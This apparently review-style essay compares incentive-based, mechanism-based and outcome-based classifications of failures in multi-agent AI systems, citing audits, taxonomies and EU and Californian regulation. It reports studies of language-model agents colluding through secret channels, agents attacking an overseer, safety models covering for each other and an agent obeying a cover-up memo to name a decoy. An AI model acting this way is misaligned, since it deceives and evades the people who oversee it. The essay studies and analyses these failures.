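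The phone call between the petrol stations' owners would be a clear case of illegal collusion. The agents that learned to punish price cuts are much harder to classify that way, since the owners never made contact. Calvano and colleagues warned in 2020 that this kind of collusion would defy antitrust policy, which typically targeted explicit agreements. Hammond and colleagues' category is therefore wider than the legal one, so a risk assessor who finds collusion in their sense has not necessarily found anything illegal.

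### Measuring collusion as a loss

Two works from 2026 define collusion for groups of language models without relying on the agents' own goals. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits groups of agents that are meant to cooperate, such as those that allocate patients within hospitals, share out software tasks or schedule meetings. It defines collusion as an attack in which a coalition within the group coordinates to steer the system away from its intended objective.

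Nakamura and colleagues write that objective as a formula F, which gives a total score to any combination of the agents' choices. The best possible score is known or can be calculated, so an auditor can subtract the actual score from it to get the loss. For example, if the best schedule would score 100 and the agents' schedule scores 80, the loss is 20. They also calculate a loss for each agent, which is the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average loss of agents outside the coalition minus the average loss of agents inside it.

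In the main experiment, two agents had a secret channel but were not told to misuse it. The coalition's advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models tested, and in 15 when the agents were told to maximise their combined reward.

The result without a prompt is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect and the advantage rose or fell at random, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show an increase about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of simply having another channel. The result with a prompt is much less likely to be due to chance, but in that case the models were asked to favour the coalition.

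Messages in the audit can also be misleading. Another language model read the conversations and scored them for signs of collusion. Without the prompt, this score rose by at least one point out of five in only 2 of the 19 models, far fewer than the number that showed a coalition advantage. Agents running on Kimi-K2 models often showed the opposite pattern, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They planned to collude but then chose actions that did little harm.

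A measure based on loss can also miss collusion. In one hospital experiment, Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions of agents to help themselves while leaving the overall score unchanged. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage over the other agents, yet the overall loss was about the same as for honest agents. Measuring the coalition's advantage reveals the collusion, but Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition.

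Hammond and colleagues' first question, whether people wanted the agents to cooperate, is also hard to answer for these hospital agents. The hospital wanted all of them to cooperate, but it didn't want two of them to cooperate against the rest. An assessor therefore has to ask which kinds of cooperation people wanted, since a single answer for the whole system may be wrong.

### Defining collusion by communication and harm

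Rose and colleagues say that a group of agents colludes when the agents exchange information and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. The information can pass through intermediaries, and observing another agent's past actions also counts. A stricter version of the definition also requires that the agents would not have taken the harmful actions without communicating. Rose and colleagues drop this condition because an auditor can't always rerun the agents to check it.

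Rose and colleagues wrote their definition partly in response to Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), whose authors include Hammond. The earlier definition says that agents collude if a change in their strategies makes all of them better off and every one of their victims worse off. Foxabbott and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming that artificial systems have intentions. Rose and colleagues reply that the payoffs reintroduce intention, because an auditor has to know what each agent values to say whether it is better off. They doubt that language models have coherent preferences of this kind. They also note that no agent ended up worse off in the attack on Hugging Face, and that what mattered was the harm to a third party.

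| Definition | What the auditor has to know | Does it require the agents' own goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Foxabbott and colleagues | How the change in strategies affects every colluder's and victim's payoff | Yes |
| Nakamura and colleagues | The system's intended objective and the members of the coalition | No |
| Rose and colleagues | Who exchanged information, and which actions an outside party considers harmful | No |

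Of the two definitions from 2026, only the one in *Colosseum* requires knowing a goal, and that goal is the system designer's. An auditor therefore doesn't have to infer goals from behaviour, but still has to decide whose wishes count. In the petrol station example, the high price scores 6 out of a possible 6, with zero loss, if the intended objective is the stations' combined profit, but it produces the largest possible loss if the objective is to save drivers money.

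Rose and colleagues' definition also separates the three ways the stations could have reached the high price. The agents that learned to punish price cuts react to each other's past prices, so they collude if the outside party considers the high price harmful. The agents that stopped experimenting ignore each other, so they do not collude. The agents whose owners agreed by phone may not collude either, since the owners communicated and the agents only followed a fixed instruction, though a competition lawyer would find that odd. The definition suits an operator who monitors agents, but not an authority that also has to investigate the people behind them.

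### Is the category still useful?

A defender of the classification can accept that collusion rests on a different test and argue that it needs one. The high price at the petrol stations is on the Pareto frontier, so a scheme based only on the two agents' goals would not count it as a failure. The high price would stay on the frontier even if the drivers were added to the payoff table, because a low price would make them better off but cut each station's profit from 3 to 1. Only a judgement about what people want from a market makes the high price a failure.

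This is a strong reply, because unwanted cooperation is easy to overlook. Hammond and colleagues point out that earlier research agendas on cooperation between AI systems focused on achieving it. Several proposals for making AI safe also depend on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one model checks another's work. An assessor whose checklist covered only miscoordination and conflict would have no reason to ask what happens if those two models help each other.

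Incentives are also relevant to collusion. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict could get worse as AI systems become more capable, and their warning also covers collusion, since in both cases what the agents pursue is in tension with the outcome people want.

The reply justifies having the category, but not leaving collusion unsorted by the agents' goals, as the classification allows, because those goals affect which remedies could work. Suppose a regulator paid a station a bonus of 2 for each day it undercut the other. Undercutting would then gain an agent 3 and still cost it at most 2 the next day, so rivals that had learned to punish price cuts would have a reason to stop cooperating.

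If both agents instead pursued the stations' combined profit, neither would undercut the other without the bonus, because doing so would reduce that profit from 6 to 4. With the bonus, they could take turns undercutting each other and still collect 6 every day, with the bonus making up the lost profit. Separating the agents would not help much either, since each would charge the high price if it expected the other to do the same. The regulator would have to change what the agents pursue or who controls them.

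An assessor could keep this information by answering both questions for every failure. For the rival stations, the assessor would record that the owners wanted the cooperation, the competition authority did not, and the agents had different goals. For two safety models that cover for each other, the assessor would record that the developer did not want the cooperation and, if anyone could establish it, whether the models had the same goal.

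## Would classifying by mechanism work better?

An assessor may know what people wanted and how the agents' goals relate, but still be unable to explain a failure. Hammond and colleagues assign none of their three categories to five of their case studies. They mark only the risk factors each one illustrates.

| Case study without a category | Risk factors it illustrates |
|---|---|
| A model repeatedly rewrites news articles | Information asymmetries, network effects |
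| An adversarial attack spreads from agent to agent | Network effects, multi-agent security |
| The 2010 Flash Crash | Network effects, destabilising dynamics |
| Someone combines several safe models to get around safeguards | Emergent agency, multi-agent security |
| Agents attack an overseer without being prompted to | Multi-agent security |

Goals may play a part in a failure even if the classification has no category for it. An agent that attacks its overseer may well want something that the overseer is blocking. The Flash Crash is a better example of a failure that the agents' goals do not explain.

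### The Flash Crash as a feedback loop

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues describe the crash as a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the loop in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A large investor was using a program to sell futures contracts whose value followed a share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

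A simplified model shows how such a loop can get out of control. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts in an ordinary minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. If last minute's volume was V, this minute's volume is B + 0.09kV. Volume settles at about 1.8 times B if k is 5, and at 10 times B if k is 10. If k is above about 11, volume grows without limit.

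Nobody in this model has to want prices to fall. The high-frequency traders had an incentive to pass contracts on quickly, because holding them in a falling market is risky. But they have that incentive every day, so it alone can't explain why the market crashed that day. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that the high-frequency programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but did not cause it. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading interrupted the loop without changing anyone's goals.

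The traders' interests were mixed, but to call the crash a conflict, we would also have to show that another available outcome was better for at least one trader and worse for none. That is hard because anyone who bought at the bottom gained from the people who sold there. Even if we could show this, the label would leave out the 9% rule, which an exchange would need to know about to prevent a repeat.

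### Were the fishing agents selfish or short-sighted?

Hammond and colleagues classify the GovSim experiments as conflict. In these simulations, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the best of the 15 models they tested, the shared resource lasted to the end in only about 54% of runs.

Hammond and colleagues describe the result as a clash between individual incentives and collective welfare. They compare it to earlier experiments in which agents that saw another agent take too much responded by taking more themselves. In their own paper, *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues put more weight on poor foresight. They suggest that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group.

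A small example shows how much foresight matters. Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they fish, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes.

If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain, the lake refills, and each agent catches 120 tonnes over a year. If each takes 12 tonnes a month, the lake holds 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty it. Each has then caught only 32 tonnes.

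An agent that cared only about its own catch would still prefer 120 tonnes to 32. If all five agents take 12 because they haven't done the calculation, selfishness is a poor explanation. However, foresight doesn't remove the temptation to take slightly more than the others, so both problems can occur together.

Piatti and colleagues found that agents preserved the resource for longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This fits the foresight explanation, but the prompt both helps the agent predict the collapse and gives it a moral reason to hold back. A cleaner test would put one agent alone on the lake. If it still emptied the lake, selfishness could not be the cause, because there would be no other agent to exploit.

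The collapse counts as "conflict" under Hammond and colleagues' definition whether or not selfishness caused it. But a reader who sees the word is likely to assume that it did. An assessor who assumed this might spend effort on punishing agents for greed when they had only miscalculated.

### How MAST sorts failures

Much of the recent work on mechanisms builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Expert annotators read 150 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did during a task) and described what had gone wrong without using a fixed list of categories. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into 14 failure modes.

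To test the definitions, annotators labelled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. They reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building groups of agents. A language model labelled traces at this scale, and its kappa with the human experts was 0.77.

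| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | An agent disobeys its task, disobeys its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history or does not know when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input or acts against its own reasoning |
| Task verification | The agents stop too early, check their work incompletely or not at all, or check it incorrectly |

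In *MAESTRO*, a set of tools for testing groups of agents, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe "inter-agent misalignment" as a breakdown in the flow of critical information. They include planning errors and an individual model's hallucinations under this heading. Two agents with the same goal can be "misaligned" in this sense if one misunderstands the other, even though the name suggests opposed goals.

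MAST works well for the research firm's missed handovers. The traces would show that the checker never opened the folder in the first hour, but saw the answer in the third hour and ignored it. An investigator could then classify the first case as a failure to communicate and the second as ignored input, without having to work out whether the checker's goal had changed.

However, MAST was built for agents that work together on a task, and Bisconti and colleagues point out that it covers only risks that come directly from how such a system is designed. It would not help much in classifying the failure at the petrol stations, where agents learned to keep prices high, because those agents can follow their instructions and process every price correctly without making a detectable mistake.

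### Three broader classifications

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for organisations that control all their own agents. They define a failure mode as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail, and they identify six failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens |
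|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error spreads and grows as others rely on it |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do |
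| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue objectives that make sense individually but give a worse result for the group |

Only the last depends on how the agents' own objectives relate. Reid and colleagues include it because those objectives can conflict even when one organisation sets up every agent. The warehouse robots that blocked each other in an aisle are an example, since the firm's software scored each robot on its own parcels.

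An assessor can use this list before anything has gone wrong. Reid and colleagues describe typical ways of organising agents, such as a central agent that delegates work to specialists, and identify the failure modes most likely in each. They recommend ways to measure the risk, including simulations, data from real use and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Because no single method is very reliable for language models, they advise combining several and increasing the system's exposure to real consequences in stages.

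The research firm can measure monoculture collapse without considering either agent's incentives. Suppose the searcher and the checker are each wrong on 10% of test questions. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 8%, the checker misses most of the searcher's mistakes. A different model might make a better checker even if its own error rate were somewhat higher.

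Reid and colleagues don't judge how much harm a failure would do or how to respond to it, because both depend on the organisation. They also leave out agents that belong to different organisations, and Hammond and colleagues expect many mixed-motive interactions between such agents.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems study risks that emerge from interactions between agents and could harm a large part of society. They survey earlier work, construct detailed scenarios and look for patterns that could lead to such harm. They then group the risks they found into a taxonomy.

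Darius and colleagues describe an electricity grid in which AI agents trade energy, and consider what would happen if the agents all copied one another's trades, tacitly colluded, behaved chaotically or developed their own means of communication. In another scenario, about social welfare, interacting agents could end up scoring citizens even though nobody had designed a scoring system.

A grid operator could use the scenarios to check which of these patterns its own system allows. Darius and colleagues also developed Agentology, a type of diagram that shows the connections between agents. The diagrams could help an operator see, for example, that many trading agents react to the same price signal. But a scenario shows only how a failure could happen, not how likely it is. Darius and colleagues stress that risks depend on the domain, so a pattern found in energy trading may not occur elsewhere.

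Bisconti and colleagues sort risks by the size of the group in which they appear, and list observable signs of them. Micro-level risks arise in groups of about two to five agents. In semantic drift, for example, agents gradually come to mean different things by the same words and need more and more clarification. Meso-level risks appear in groups of dozens to hundreds, such as when agents agree too early on a mistaken conclusion. At the macro level, the whole system departs from what its designers intended.

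They also propose simple measures, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. An assessor could plant a harmless false statement in a test system and time its spread. If it reached 50 of 100 agents in two minutes with one network design and in an hour with another, the slower network would give a human supervisor more time to intervene, although it might also spread corrections more slowly.

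Bisconti and colleagues' classification also includes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, as macro-level risks. They define these terms differently from Hammond and colleagues, comparing miscoordination to the overuse of a shared resource. The Gradient Institute's list also includes mixed motives, and tacit collusion is one of the Fraunhofer patterns. These classifications therefore still include the agents' incentives, as one source of failure among several.

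The signs that Bisconti and colleagues list also show why it's hard to leave incentives out. They expect false consensus to reduce the variety of the agents' ideas, and collusion to make their outputs more similar. If 20 agents give nearly the same answer, an observer might be seeing either one. To tell them apart, the observer has to ask whether the agents share a blind spot or gain something by agreeing.

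### Do people agree about mechanisms?

MAST's kappa of 0.88 suggests that trained readers can recognise mechanisms reliably, but later figures are less encouraging. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, gave 200 web tasks to agents built with three frameworks and collected 536 failed runs. They then reduced MAST's failure modes to four common patterns: the agent violates a constraint, repeats itself without making progress, continues despite an unresolved error, or produces a plan, actions and results that contradict one another.

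Three annotators independently chose every pattern that applied to a run and picked one as the main pattern. They also marked the earliest step at which the trace gave grounds for intervening.

| What the annotators had to identify | Agreement between the three |
|---|---|
| The main pattern | Kappa of 0.62 |
| The type of step at which to intervene | Kappa of 0.81 |
| The exact step | All three agreed in 74% of runs, and at least two in 96% |

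The annotators agreed more about where to intervene than about which pattern a failure showed. The lower agreement on the pattern matters because Luan and colleagues had trained the annotators on examples and given them shared guidance, and there were only four patterns to choose from. An agent that ignores an error message and tries the same link five times has arguably both repeated itself and failed to resolve an error, so the main pattern may not be obvious.

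A fourth annotator then reviewed every run. In 21% of cases, this annotator's final set of patterns differed from the first three annotators' combined list. This suggests that a single reader's diagnosis needs checking, although 21% isn't a straightforward error rate, because the combined list includes any pattern that only one annotator chose.

The kappa of 0.84 for Cobben and colleagues' scenarios doesn't show that incentive labels are more reliable, because those scenarios spelled out what each side wanted. In a fair comparison, the same people would label the same real failures both by incentive and by mechanism.

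Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) report higher agreement in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied debates in which several models discussed a question over several rounds before giving a joint answer. They used 3,211 failed debates to build a taxonomy with six broad categories, including failures in reasoning, reaching consensus and recovering from mistakes. Three annotators labelled each of 200 failed debates with every category that applied.

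Pitre and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either used. If one annotator chooses two labels and another chooses only one of those two, the index is 1/2. The annotators reached 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the more specific ones.

Unlike kappa, the Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement. That could matter a great deal here, because recovery failures occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. Two annotators who assigned both labels to every debate without reading it would get a perfect score of 1.

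There is stronger evidence that the taxonomy is not just a product of the labels annotators were given. Before showing annotators the taxonomy, Pitre and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words what had gone wrong. About 98% of the problems the annotators described fitted one of the six broad categories, and 93% fitted a more specific one.

### Which error caused the failure?

A trace usually contains more than one mistake, and many mistakes do no lasting harm. Using a labelling process that did not reveal the outcome, Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended in the correct answer. An investigator who reads only failed runs will therefore nearly always find something to blame, whether or not it caused the failure.

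Comparing failed and successful debates helps to identify which errors matter.

| Type of error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Suppose half of all debates fail. Finding a reasoning error doesn't change the estimated chance of failure, because such errors are equally common in failed and successful debates. Finding that the agents have stuck to a wrong framing of the question raises it to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.08), or about 88%. Assessors can use this kind of calculation to estimate risk without knowing the agents' goals.

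The percentages may not apply to current systems, because Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them very small. Some errors are also so close to the outcome that they explain little. For example, agents that end with a wrong answer would usually be expected to have failed to recover from a mistake.

The same behaviour can also count as different errors depending on its effect. When agents keep changing their answers, Pitre and colleagues call it a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and a recovery failure if it draws the agents away from a correction they had already received. An annotator therefore has to judge what role the behaviour played, and can't assign a label from the words in the trace alone.

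### Are mechanisms easier to observe than goals?

Classifying by mechanism has a clear advantage because mechanisms are easier to verify than goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not identify its goal without further assumptions. A claim about a mechanism is partly a claim about events, such as whether a message arrived or whether an agent opened a file, and these can be checked in a good log.

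An investigator can also test whether an event caused the failure by changing it and watching what happens. But rerunning the task is a poor test, because language models often behave differently the second time. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks from the beginning, the same failure occurred only 68% of the time, and 41% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. If an investigator changes a message and the next run succeeds, it might have succeeded without the change.

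Luan and colleagues therefore built SymTrace, which records the result of every call to a model or an outside tool. During a replay, it feeds these results back to the agents until they reach a chosen step, and then the agents continue freely. This raised the rate at which the same failure recurred to 81%, so some randomness remained even when the early part of the run stayed fixed.

The researchers used the method to find the step that looked responsible for each failure, then intervened there by giving the agent evidence of the problem. A single attempt repaired 20% of the failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired only 7% with three attempts. This suggests that it helps to know where a failure occurred and what type it is. However, most failures remained unrepaired, and some of the repairs might have come from letting the model try the step again.

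An investigator can only use such methods if someone has kept the necessary records. Ma and colleagues note that commercial agent systems often show a summary of the agents' reasoning but much less of what happened inside the system. In their tests, repeated runs tended to involve the same interactions between agents, but in a varying order. An investigator who sees two agents exchange messages in every run may therefore understand the system's structure but still misidentify the message that set off the failure.

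Records are especially hard to obtain when the agents belong to different organisations. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* In one of their legal tasks, an agent said that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that held the document. An outside observer could not tell this mistake from a deliberate lie without logs of what each agent had done. Gaps in those logs can also make an honest agent seem to have invented something.

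Mechanisms are easier to observe when one organisation runs all the agents and keeps detailed logs. The advantage shrinks when the evidence is split between several owners, who may each have reasons not to share it.

### When agents serve different principals

Shekkizhar and colleagues also provide the strongest argument against classifying failures by mechanism instead of incentives. They ran agents more than 2,500 times in 488 scenarios. Each agent acted for its own principal, had private documents and tools, and could communicate with the others only by message. In some scenarios the principals wanted the same thing, in some their interests partly clashed, and in others they were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller.

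When agents work for different parties, the same act can be a failure by one agent and faithful service by another. MAST counts withholding information as a failure, which makes sense if the agents are working together on one task. But a buyer's agent should not tell the seller the highest price it can pay. Shekkizhar and colleagues contrast a negotiator that withholds information with a compliance agent that does so to cover something up. In both cases, a log would show the same event, that the agent had information and did not pass it on.

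One of their security scenarios is harder to classify. An agent received a private memo with instructions not to name the computer behind an attack and to tell a different story. After another agent sent it proof of which computer was responsible, the first agent filed a report that named a decoy.

The agent in this case had received and stored the evidence, and the memo explains why it left the evidence out. Judged by mechanism alone, the case looks like MAST's failure to use another agent's input, but better communication between the agents would not help if the agent was instructed to ignore what it learned. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore classify the case as "instruction over evidence", one of 20 failure modes in their taxonomy.

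They also found that an outcome can look successful while one of the principals has been badly served. In a dispute over a service failure, a customer's agent and a vendor's agent agreed on a payment of $24,000, and the settlement passed all ten automatic checks. But the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had told the customer what caused the service failure, which its principal had forbidden. The message arrived and the customer's agent could read it, so the communication worked, and it was a failure only from the vendor's point of view.

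This reply brings back the principals' interests, but not necessarily the agents' hidden goals. The vendor's instructions to its agent are on record, so an investigator can compare them with what the agent did without knowing what the agent wanted. This avoids much of the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour. The reply still has the problem that instructions can be incomplete or, as in the cover-up, improper.

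Classifying failures by incentives does not make mechanisms unnecessary. Only six of the 20 failure modes concern an agent's conduct towards its principal or the rules of the interaction. The other 14 involve finding and using other agents, keeping consistent records, and checking claims, and most of these can occur whether or not the principals' interests agree. For example, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case, among partners or opponents, in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

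The principals' interests still affect how dangerous a lack of verification is. A partner's false claim is usually a mistake, whereas an opponent may make one on purpose. An assessor who recorded only "no verification" would give the same label to a colleague's typing error and a seller's lie about its stock, even though the seller has a reason to lie again.

Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that their automatic tagging may have missed some failures, although people checked the most important tags. They also tested each model only with software that suited it, so they make claims about which failures occur, not how often each system produces them.

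Some failures can be detected only by knowing the agents' interests. In the contract negotiations, the two sides filed matching, valid agreements in 175 cases. In 73 of these, or 42%, different terms would have produced a larger joint gain. The two copies of each contract agreed, so looking for lost messages or inconsistent records would not reveal the loss. Shekkizhar and colleagues could detect it only because they had designed the negotiations and knew what each set of terms was worth to each side.

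## Would classifying by outcome work better?

An investigator can know that a message went missing without knowing how much harm that did. A missed handover makes a client wait at the research firm but could kill a patient in a hospital. Risk assessors therefore often start from the outcome, meaning the resulting harm, whatever its cause.

Investigators who classify failures by outcome can measure harm in deaths, hours without power or money lost. The incentive-based category "conflict" has no typical severity, since Hammond and colleagues apply the word to wars as well as to overfished lakes. Investigators can also record a harm without knowing any agent's goal.

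### The steps of a risk assessment

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under this definition, a clash between two agents' goals is not in itself a risk. Someone first has to work out what harm it could lead to and how likely that harm is.

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, divides risk assessment into three steps, which Reid and colleagues apply to groups of agents.

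| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could happen? | A list of failure modes |
| Analysis | What can we measure about impact and likelihood? | Measurements, and methods for making them |
| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable, or does it need treatment? | Priorities and a decision |

In AI research, "evaluation" usually means a technical test of a model. Here it means the decision that follows such tests.

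Different classifications suit the three questions, although this is an inference and not part of the standard. During identification, mechanisms and incentives are better prompts than outcomes. An assessor already knows that the power could go out, but asking whether two agents might wait for each other can reveal a new problem. During analysis, likelihood depends mainly on how a failure comes about, and severity depends on the harm. Evaluation relies most on outcomes, because the people who set priorities have to compare multi-agent failures with storms and burglaries, which share only the harm they do.

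Reid and colleagues call mapping failure modes to organisational impacts the critical step towards evaluation. Without that step, even a complete list of mechanisms doesn't show which ones deserve money and attention.

### One power outage with three causes

In a hypothetical regional electricity grid, separate AI agents control two large backup batteries, one in the north and a larger one in the south. One winter evening, a power station in the north fails, and both batteries have to take over within ten minutes. They don't, and 200,000 homes lose power for six hours. Two people who depend on breathing machines at home die, and businesses lose €40 million.

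This could have happened in at least three ways:

- One company owns both batteries but bought the agents from different suppliers. The northern agent follows a convention that the larger battery starts first, and the southern agent follows a convention that the battery nearest the fault starts first. Each waits for the other.
- Rival companies own the batteries. The grid operator will pay up to €100,000 for the two together, which is far more than their costs. Each agent bids €60,000 in the hope that the other will settle for less, and time runs out.
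- The grid operator asks each battery for 80 megawatts. A transmission fault drops a digit from one message, so the southern agent supplies 8 megawatts, exactly as the message it received told it to.

The outcome is the same in all three cases. From it, a regulator can see how serious the outage was, compare it with outages caused by storms, and judge how much is worth spending to prevent another. The regulator can also identify safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as a backup battery for each breathing machine, which might have saved both lives in every case.

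An engineer who has to stop the next outage learns much less from the same label.

| Cause | Incentive category | What would have prevented the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing conventions | Miscoordination | One rule for which battery starts first |
| Rival bids | Conflict | A price agreed in advance |
| Corrupted message | Unclear | A check that the agent received the right number |

Each remedy would have failed in the other two cases. Agreeing on a price doesn't help when both batteries already belong to one company, and a rule about which battery starts first doesn't divide a fee between rivals. In the first two cases, checking the numbers would only have confirmed that nothing was wrong with the messages.

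An engineer can't always choose a repair from the incentive label either. The corrupted message could count as miscoordination, since the agents fell short of the best result even though they may have shared a goal. It would then be in the same category as the clashing conventions, although it needs a different repair.

The cause of an outage also affects which remedies a regulator should buy. Suppose that in an average region the yearly chance of this outage is 2% from clashing conventions, 1% from rival bids and 0.5% from corrupted messages. The total is about 3.5%, so at €40 million per outage the expected financial loss is about €1.4 million a year. If each remedy works perfectly and costs €300,000 a year, a common rule prevents an expected yearly loss of €800,000 and an agreed price prevents €400,000. Checking messages prevents only €200,000, which is less than it costs. A regulator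 who knew only the total would know that the outage deserved attention, but not which remedies to buy. Counting the deaths as well could make all three worth buying.

Researchers who test individual agents face a similar choice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies some harms from an agent's use of tools by root cause instead of surface behaviour. For example, an agent that gains permissions it should not have may have made a mistake or be following an attacker's hidden instructions.

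Li and colleagues also ranked 12 models on four safety tests, which covered misuse by the user, hidden instructions from attackers, and agents that break rules to reach a target. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no better than chance. This suggests that an assessor can't test an agent against one cause of harm and assume that the result holds for another, though there were too few models and tests to prove that the rankings are unrelated.

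### What companies have to report

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the aims as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains, an incident counts as serious under the Act if a malfunction or other event involving an AI system causes any of these, directly or indirectly:

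- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Three of these are harms. The other, third in the list, is a breach of the law, which can occur even if nobody can identify an injury. Nothing in the list depends on what an AI system was pursuing or on whether several systems interacted.

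The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027.

If the outage happened after that date and the battery agents counted as high-risk systems, the two deaths would make it reportable whichever of the three causes was responsible. Without the deaths, it would be less clear whether the outage was reportable. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), says the draft guidance counts a disruption as serious if it results in an imminent threat. But the disruption must also be irreversible, and the power came back after six hours. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many terms in the definition as undefined or vague. The boundaries of outcome categories can therefore be disputed too.

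The definition also refers to "an AI system" in the singular. In the clashing conventions case, each supplier could examine its own agent and find that it had followed its rule. The word "indirectly" may be broad enough to cover both agents, but neither supplier would know it had something to report until somebody reconstructed how the agents interacted. An investigator can record an outcome without knowing an agent's goal, but needs some knowledge of the mechanism to attribute that outcome to an AI system.

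Some failures among agents would not appear in these reports. For example, a slightly higher petrol price doesn't fit easily under any of the four headings, even if pricing agents colluded to produce it.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as large language models with many uses, can follow a voluntary EU code of practice. Under the code, an incident's outcome determines whether and how quickly they must report it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The provider also has to explain the mechanism by describing the chain of events and analysing the root cause.

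Incentives also appear in the code. An appendix on the sources of systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society, includes a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems. These are Hammond and colleagues' three categories, but the code lists them as possible causes for a provider to examine, not as incidents to report.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 to regulate the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk by both the outcome and what the model does. The outcome threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or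 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Two deaths and €40 million in losses are far below that threshold. Even if the outage had killed 60 people, the clashing conventions would not clearly fit anything on the list, whereas an agent that caused the same deaths by hacking the grid without human oversight would. Legislators who wanted to prevent large harms still found it necessary to specify how those harms come about.

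### How the AI Risk Repository separates causes from harms

The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. It classifies each risk in two ways. One classification covers causes and has three parts.

| Question | Answers, with the share of risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | A human (38%), an AI system (42%), other or unclear (20%) |
| Was it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes (35%), no (35%), unclear (30%) |
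| When does it occur? | Before deployment (13%), after deployment (62%), both or unclear (25%) |

These figures describe what people have written about, not how often anything goes wrong.

The causal classification would separate a deliberate attack on the grid from an accident, but would hardly separate the three accidents from each other. In both the clashing conventions and the rival bids, AI systems make decisions after deployment that lead to an outage none of the agents expected. The corrupted message might differ only in having an unclear cause.

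Asking about intent also brings the agents' goals back into the classification. If the rival agents knew that an outage was likely and still held out for more money, the outage might count as an expected result of pursuing a goal. An investigator would have to find out what the agents expected. The repository avoids this problem by recording only what each document states about intent and marking the rest as unclear.

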